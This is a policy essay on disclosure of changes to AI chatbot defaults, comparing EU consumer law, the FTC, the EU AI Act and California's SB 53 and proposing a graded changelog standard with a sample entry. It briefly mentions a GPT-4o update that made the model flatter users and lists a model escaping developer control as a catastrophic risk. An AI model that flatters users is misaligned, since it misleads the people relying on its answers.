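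The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a weapons attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

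A changed system prompt or reasoning setting would rarely require a new report, because neither changes the model's weights and SB 53 refers to a modified version of the model rather than of the product around it. Even if a lower reasoning default counted as a substantial modification, the developer could publish everything on the list without mentioning thinking time.

SB 53 leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. xAI's December 2025 framework gave no test for this. The version it adopted in June (xAI, 2026) lists occasions for re-evaluating a model, such as a serious incident or the release of an updated model, but still doesn't define a substantial modification. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require companies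 to update a model's system card when they have "substantially modified" the model, so the meaning of that phrase would still be open to dispute.

Another part of SB 53 could require notice of some prompt changes. xAI's frameworks list system prompts among its safeguards because xAI uses them to tell its models to refuse dangerous requests. A large developer must follow its own framework and publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days. If xAI stopped using prompts as a safeguard, it would probably have to disclose that. It could reword a prompt to make Grok friendlier or terser without this notice.

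Intent matters more under SB 53 than in consumer law, but only for some violations. A developer that fails to publish a required report breaks the law whatever its reason. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless statement could therefore still be a violation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

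The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog claimed OpenAI had broken the law when it released the model, the company's first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its own risk framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

Congress could still replace these rules. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. In December, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, but thought they might lead to a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

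### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and to give certain information to businesses that build the models into their own products. The companies must also publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires a company to tell a chatbot's subscribers that a default has changed.

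Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. Many follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, they report on each model's risks to the EU's AI Office and update the report when those risks change.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, explains how OpenAI's practices align with both the code and SB 53. OpenAI says it will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for considering the risks acceptable. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether an update is needed.

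By this test, a changed system prompt would require an update only if it made the model materially more dangerous, for instance by removing an important safety instruction. Cutting the default amount of reasoning would almost never require one, because a model that thinks less is usually less capable. Raising it is more likely to matter to regulators, especially if the model can then complete dangerous tasks it previously failed. Subscribers, however, are more likely to complain about a cut.

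Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models for negligent as well as intentional breaches.

### A cut in default reasoning under each rule

Suppose a company sells a chatbot subscription for $20 a month. On June 1, 2027, it cuts the average thinking time at the default setting from 40 seconds to 20, without changing the setting's name or telling anyone. The company's tests show no effect on easy questions, but the share of hard questions answered correctly falls from 80 to 72 percent. Subscribers can't restore the old thinking time.

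| Rule | Who is bound | Does the cut trigger it? | What must the company say, and when? | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 19, EU digital services | Businesses selling to consumers | Yes | Clear notice; in advance and with a right to cancel if the harm is more than minor | No |
| Point 23d, EU unfair practices | Businesses selling to consumers | Only if the cut is a "software update" | That the update will make the service worse | No, but knowledge may |
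| US ban on deception | Most businesses | Only if customers are likely to be misled about something important | Enough to correct the false impression | No |
| US ban on unfairness | Most businesses | Doubtful | No set notice | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models | Almost certainly not | Nothing to subscribers | Negligence is enough for a fine |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Almost certainly not | Nothing | Only for misleading statements |

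A subscriber in France has the strongest case. An 8-point fall on hard questions is arguably more than minor for anyone who bought the plan for difficult work, and the company knew about it. To comply with Article 19, the company could have emailed subscribers on May 15 to explain the cut and their right to cancel until July 1. Its contract would also need to allow the change for a valid reason. Faster answers might be a valid reason, but a vague right to "improve" the service probably wouldn't cover a change made only to save money.

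If the company had kept the 40-second level as a free option, the French subscriber couldn't cancel on this ground, but the company should still have told them about the option before June 1.

A subscriber in Texas would need to show what the company had led customers to believe. If the company still promised 40 seconds on its sales page in June, the promise was false and probably important to people choosing the plan. The FTC could bring a case without proving that anyone had left the page up on purpose. The subscriber couldn't sue under the federal ban, which only the FTC can enforce, but might have a claim under state consumer law. If the company had promised only "advanced reasoning", the case would be much weaker, even though the subscriber's loss would be the same.

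The AI laws would be more relevant if the company had retrained the model to think less, because it would then have modified the model itself. It might have to publish a new report in California, depending on how it defines "substantially modified". The report would have to include the release date and the supported languages, but not the 8-point fall.

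## What should an AI company be expected to document?

The law seldom makes an AI company announce a changed default, so an expectation that it should do so needs another basis. The argument for one has five premises:

1. Users rely on the product to keep working as it has.
2. The change affects their results, their costs or their data.
3. They can't reliably see the change for themselves.
4. The company can record it cheaply.
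5. A record lets them respond, for example by restoring the old value or rechecking their work.

The argument also needs the moral principle that a company that changes something people rely on should spare them avoidable losses when it can easily do so. Having the right to change a product doesn't entitle a company to keep quiet about the change, although a critic could reply that users accepted the risk when they signed up. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, read the public terms of six AI providers and found that all of them reserve the right to change or discontinue the service. But companies that sell monthly subscriptions and pinned model versions invite people to rely on them.

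### How well the premises hold

| | Setting | System prompt | Retrained model | Short experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do users rely on it? | Yes | Yes, often without knowing it exists | Yes | Yes, but it disturbs few of them, briefly |
| Does the change affect them? | Often | Hard to predict | Yes, unevenly | Some of them |
| Can they see it? | Only if the product displays the value | Rarely | They may notice the style but not the errors | Rarely |
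| Can the company record it cheaply? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, though early notice may affect the results |
| Can they respond? | Yes, if they can restore the old value | Partly, with their own instructions | Partly, by rechecking work or using an older model | Not until the company tells them |

In *What to expect when models change*, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect their workflows. Organizations can have more at stake. Facchini explains that New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit counts as evidence for up to a year. If the provider rewrites a prompt in the third month, the employer's audit covers only the earlier product.

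Companies can easily misjudge how retraining will affect particular users. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer versions of six commercial AI services. Between March and November 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 improved slightly on average at answering questions, doing better on 21 percent of the test questions but worse on 14 percent. Across the six services, the researchers found 63 groups of similar test items on which performance had fallen significantly. Google's image-tagging service, for example, had improved overall, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white pictures fell by 17.7 percentage points, which a newspaper with an old photo archive would need to know.

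Developers may also miss a change. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google recorded the redirect in its changelog, but according to Facchini, the model's responses did not reveal it.

Recording a changed setting or prompt takes little work, because somebody already has to enter the new value for it to take effect. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic said it had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, so it should already have most of what a public entry needs. Retraining takes more work to document, because the company has to compare the models and interpret the differences, but it can at least publish the tests it ran before launch. A company running an experiment must already know which users got which version, or it couldn't interpret the results.

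People can respond most easily to a changed setting, but a record also helps those who can't undo a change. If ChatGPT subscribers had known about the shorter thinking time in January 2026, they could have double-checked important answers. An employer that learns of a new prompt can repeat its bias audit.

### Objections

Abraham and Bucknall favor a disclosure duty but expect providers to resist it, because it would add compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce the flexibility that silent updates give them.

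Companies also make more changes than anyone wants to read about. OpenAI raised a version of this objection after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, saying it had expected the change to be too subtle to announce. Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* (2025) describes a study of seven models by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI regulation. The group found that companies tended to reveal less about each update as they released models more gradually, which it called "documentation drift".

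The objection holds against putting a notice in the product for every change, because people would soon stop reading the notices, but it is much weaker against a searchable log. Defaults also change less often than the objection suggests. If a product had twice as many new defaults as Claude Code's weekly digests announced in 2026, users would see about one notice every 12 days, and most of those changes wouldn't need one. *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an Interconnects newsletter essay that favors openness, acknowledges that companies have limited effort and face trade-offs, but argues that small increases in transparency can do a lot of good.

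Few people read release notes, but those who do can tell the others, as WIRED did after finding OpenAI's routing change in December 2025. People also check the notes after something has gone wrong, when a dated entry can save them hours. But release notes alone are not enough to announce a worse default, because most users will have already wasted work by the time they think to check.

Disclosing a change can bias an experiment. If a company tells half its users that their answers will be shorter, those users may judge the answers more harshly because of the warning. The company can avoid much of this by telling both groups that it is testing different thinking times and that theirs may change. Any effect of the notice would then apply to both groups, so the comparison would remain useful. For model updates, OpenAI has suggested another approach, an "alpha" phase that users choose to join.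 Volunteers know they are testing something, but they may be more tolerant of faults than other subscribers.

A detailed note about a safeguard could help people evade it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* supports more disclosure about whether models follow their published rules, but recognizes that some of the information may be too sensitive to release. This is a good reason to withhold the words a filter looks for or the threshold at which it blocks a request, but it rarely justifies withholding the date of a change. According to Facchini, when Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on July 1, 2026, it documented that the model had a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Developers whose requests began to fail could learn the likely reason from that, while an attacker would learn very little.

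Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold training methods than to withhold settings. A company may not want rivals to know how much computing power it uses for each answer, but it can disclose that the new default cuts thinking time by about 40 percent. Rivals can estimate the reduction anyway by timing the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes hosting companies that wouldn't discuss suspected changes with researchers. Those companies could still have given their customers a date and the name of the affected model.

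Candor may also invite blame. When Anthropic published unflattering findings about Claude Opus 4, Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might disclose less to avoid a similar backlash. The risk is greatest when only one company is candid, because its rivals look better by staying silent. If every company had to list known limitations, an empty list would be more likely to suggest incomplete work than a flawless product. GovAI adds that disclosure can serve a company's commercial interests. Government customers, for example, may want evidence that a model will be neutral before they buy it.

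### A graded standard

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A large shift in what a model can do would require a new evaluation, and a measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to another component, such as the system prompt, the router or the amount of reasoning, would require a log entry within a fixed period. The last of these would have covered the cuts in both ChatGPT and Claude Code. The proposal is mainly for regulators, though, and a user cares less about which component changed than about what the change does. A standard for users could look like this:

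| Change | What the company publishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| A worse or costlier default for existing users | A notice in the product and a dated entry | Before the change |
| Any other setting or prompt change that users could notice | A dated entry with the old and new values | By the day of the change |
| A retrained model | The intended changes, differences in test results and known limitations | By the day of release, with later findings added |
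| A sensitive safeguard | A general entry naming the kind of request it affects | By the day of the change, or after a fixed delay if even that would help attackers |
| A short experiment | A general notice to everyone who might be included, and an entry if the change becomes the default | Before the test, and again before wider release |

"Worse" should include any default that scores lower in the company's own tests, shares more of the user's data or provides less of something the user pays for, such as thinking time. Otherwise a company could avoid giving notice by deciding that most people prefer faster answers. In an emergency, such as a security flaw, the company could make the change first and notify users the same day.

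When a company retrains a model, it should report test results for different kinds of task as well as the average, because the average can hide a decline on some tasks. It should also list any important behaviors it hasn't tested among the model's known limitations.

The safeguard row is the easiest to abuse, since a company could describe almost any embarrassing change as a safety matter. It would help to set a fixed limit on the delay, perhaps 30 days, and to require the company to eventually publish the original date.

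A user's choice deserves more protection than a default. The company should neither reset it nor change what its label means, as OpenAI did by mistake with ChatGPT's Extended setting. If the company can no longer offer the chosen level, it should ask the user to pick again. The program should store whether the user chose the value, as well as the value itself. Suppose medium is the default and a user selects it on purpose. If the program stores only "medium", it can't distinguish that user from someone who never opened the menu, and a later change of default may override a deliberate choice.

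Developers need pinned model versions and a record of any changes that pinning doesn't prevent. Facchini asked models to decide how much to invest in the same startup, varying only the founder's name and university. In September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average. A year later, the model behind the same dated name gave them about €13,000 more, and its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Facchini couldn't determine why. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no record of such a change in that period. Facchini recommends that every response include the model name the developer requested, the model that answered, and a fingerprint (a short code identifying the configuration in use).

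A machine-readable log would make a large number of entries easier to handle, because a program could pick out the ones that affect a particular plan or model. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers had a public changelog, but only two offered it in a form that software could follow automatically.

When a company gets an entry wrong, it should add a dated correction and leave the original text in place, so that readers can see what users knew at the time. Anthropic's March 4 entry on Claude Code's effort level, which left out Pro subscribers, would have been much more useful with a correction underneath.

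### A sample entry

Suppose a company called Marlow sells a chatbot with two thinking times, Long and Medium, and decides to change the default.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | March 1, 2027 |
| Takes effect | March 15, 2027, for everyone |
| Product | Marlow Chat on the web and in mobile apps; not the developer API |
| Affected users | Plus and Team subscribers who have never chosen a thinking time |
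| Old value | Long, about 30 seconds on average |
| New value | Medium, about 18 seconds on average |
| Reason | In a four-week test, fewer people on Medium gave up before the answer arrived. Medium also costs us less to run. |
| Expected cost | On 2,000 difficult test questions, the share of correct answers falls from 71 to 66 percent. We found no difference on everyday questions. We have not tested long conversations. |
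| How to revert | Settings > Thinking time > Long, at no extra charge |
| Correction, March 4 | This change also affects Education subscribers. We left them out of the original entry. |

Marlow also needs a notice in the chatbot, because the new default will be worse for some purposes. Two sentences would be enough: "From March 15, Marlow Chat will think for less time by default. You'll get answers sooner, but more answers to hard questions will be wrong." Below them, one button would keep Long and another would switch to Medium.

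The entry gives both the company's saving and the users' benefit, since a true reason can still leave out the main motive. Long and Medium keep their meanings, so anyone who has already picked a level gets the same thinking time as before. Marlow could more generously apply the new default only to new customers. Existing customers who ignore the notice would then keep the old default, at some cost to the company.

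### Planned changes in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer may choose to include a plan in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

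In a January 2025 presentation, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster, as long as accuracy stays above a level fixed beforehand. The manufacturer retrains the software, finds it 20 percent faster and just as accurate, and can release it. But to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the manufacturer must apply again because the plan doesn't cover that.

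At least one manufacturer has used such a plan for a real update. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers also had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

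The FDA also recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of the planned changes and tell users about the ones they make, for example in a version history. A plan therefore supplements a changelog.

An AI company could publish a similar plan for its defaults. Marlow might announce in January that it may adjust the default thinking time between 20 and 40 seconds, as long as accuracy on hard questions falls no more than 2 percentage points below its January level. A cut from 30 to 25 seconds that lowered accuracy by 1 point would then need only a dated entry. The change in the sample entry would break both limits, so it would need a notice in the product. Such a plan would leave room for experiments and reduce the number of notices, and users would know in advance how much the product might vary.

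Plans work only for foreseeable changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European plans for a similar system, warns that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. OpenAI would have had the same trouble with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Medical devices also have a defined purpose and agreed measures of success, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything.

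The consequences of breaking a plan also differ. The FDA warned in the December 2024 version of its guidance that departing from an authorized plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which could lead to seizure or a court order. A chatbot company that broke a voluntary plan would mostly face criticism, though it might also have misled its customers.

Medical device makers may soon need better records from AI companies. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by October 19 (FDA, 2026). Such a device can change when another company updates its underlying model, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The device maker remains responsible for evaluating the finished product. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to these updates, according to Covington (2026), another law firm.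 A dated changelog entry from the model's developer would be an obvious first step.

### Checking whether companies comply

Outsiders could compare a company's log with evidence they collect themselves, such as endpoint tests, saved copies of its documentation and recordings of the data that installed programs send. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring the share of deployed versions that have no changelog entry. They also want legal protection for researchers who test these products in good faith, because many providers' terms discourage such testing.

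These checks would miss many changes inside a chatbot. An auditor with access to the company's release system could take a random sample of changes and look for matching changelog entries. If 100 sampled changes needed an entry and all had one, the true share of missing entries would probably be below 3 percent. The auditor could report the results without publishing sensitive details.

Some commitments are easy to check from public dates. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Facchini found that each gave three months' notice for its model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say whether either applied. Either way, developers who had planned on six months had half that time to prepare.

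A missed entry would likewise show that a company had failed to inform the people affected, but not that anyone meant to hide something. Abraham and Bucknall similarly say that a low score on their scorecard reflects missing public evidence, not "misconduct or deceptive intent". The standard would still make some excuses harder to believe. If Marlow's release system required an entry before every changed default, anyone making a silent change would have to bypass that step, and the system could record who did it.
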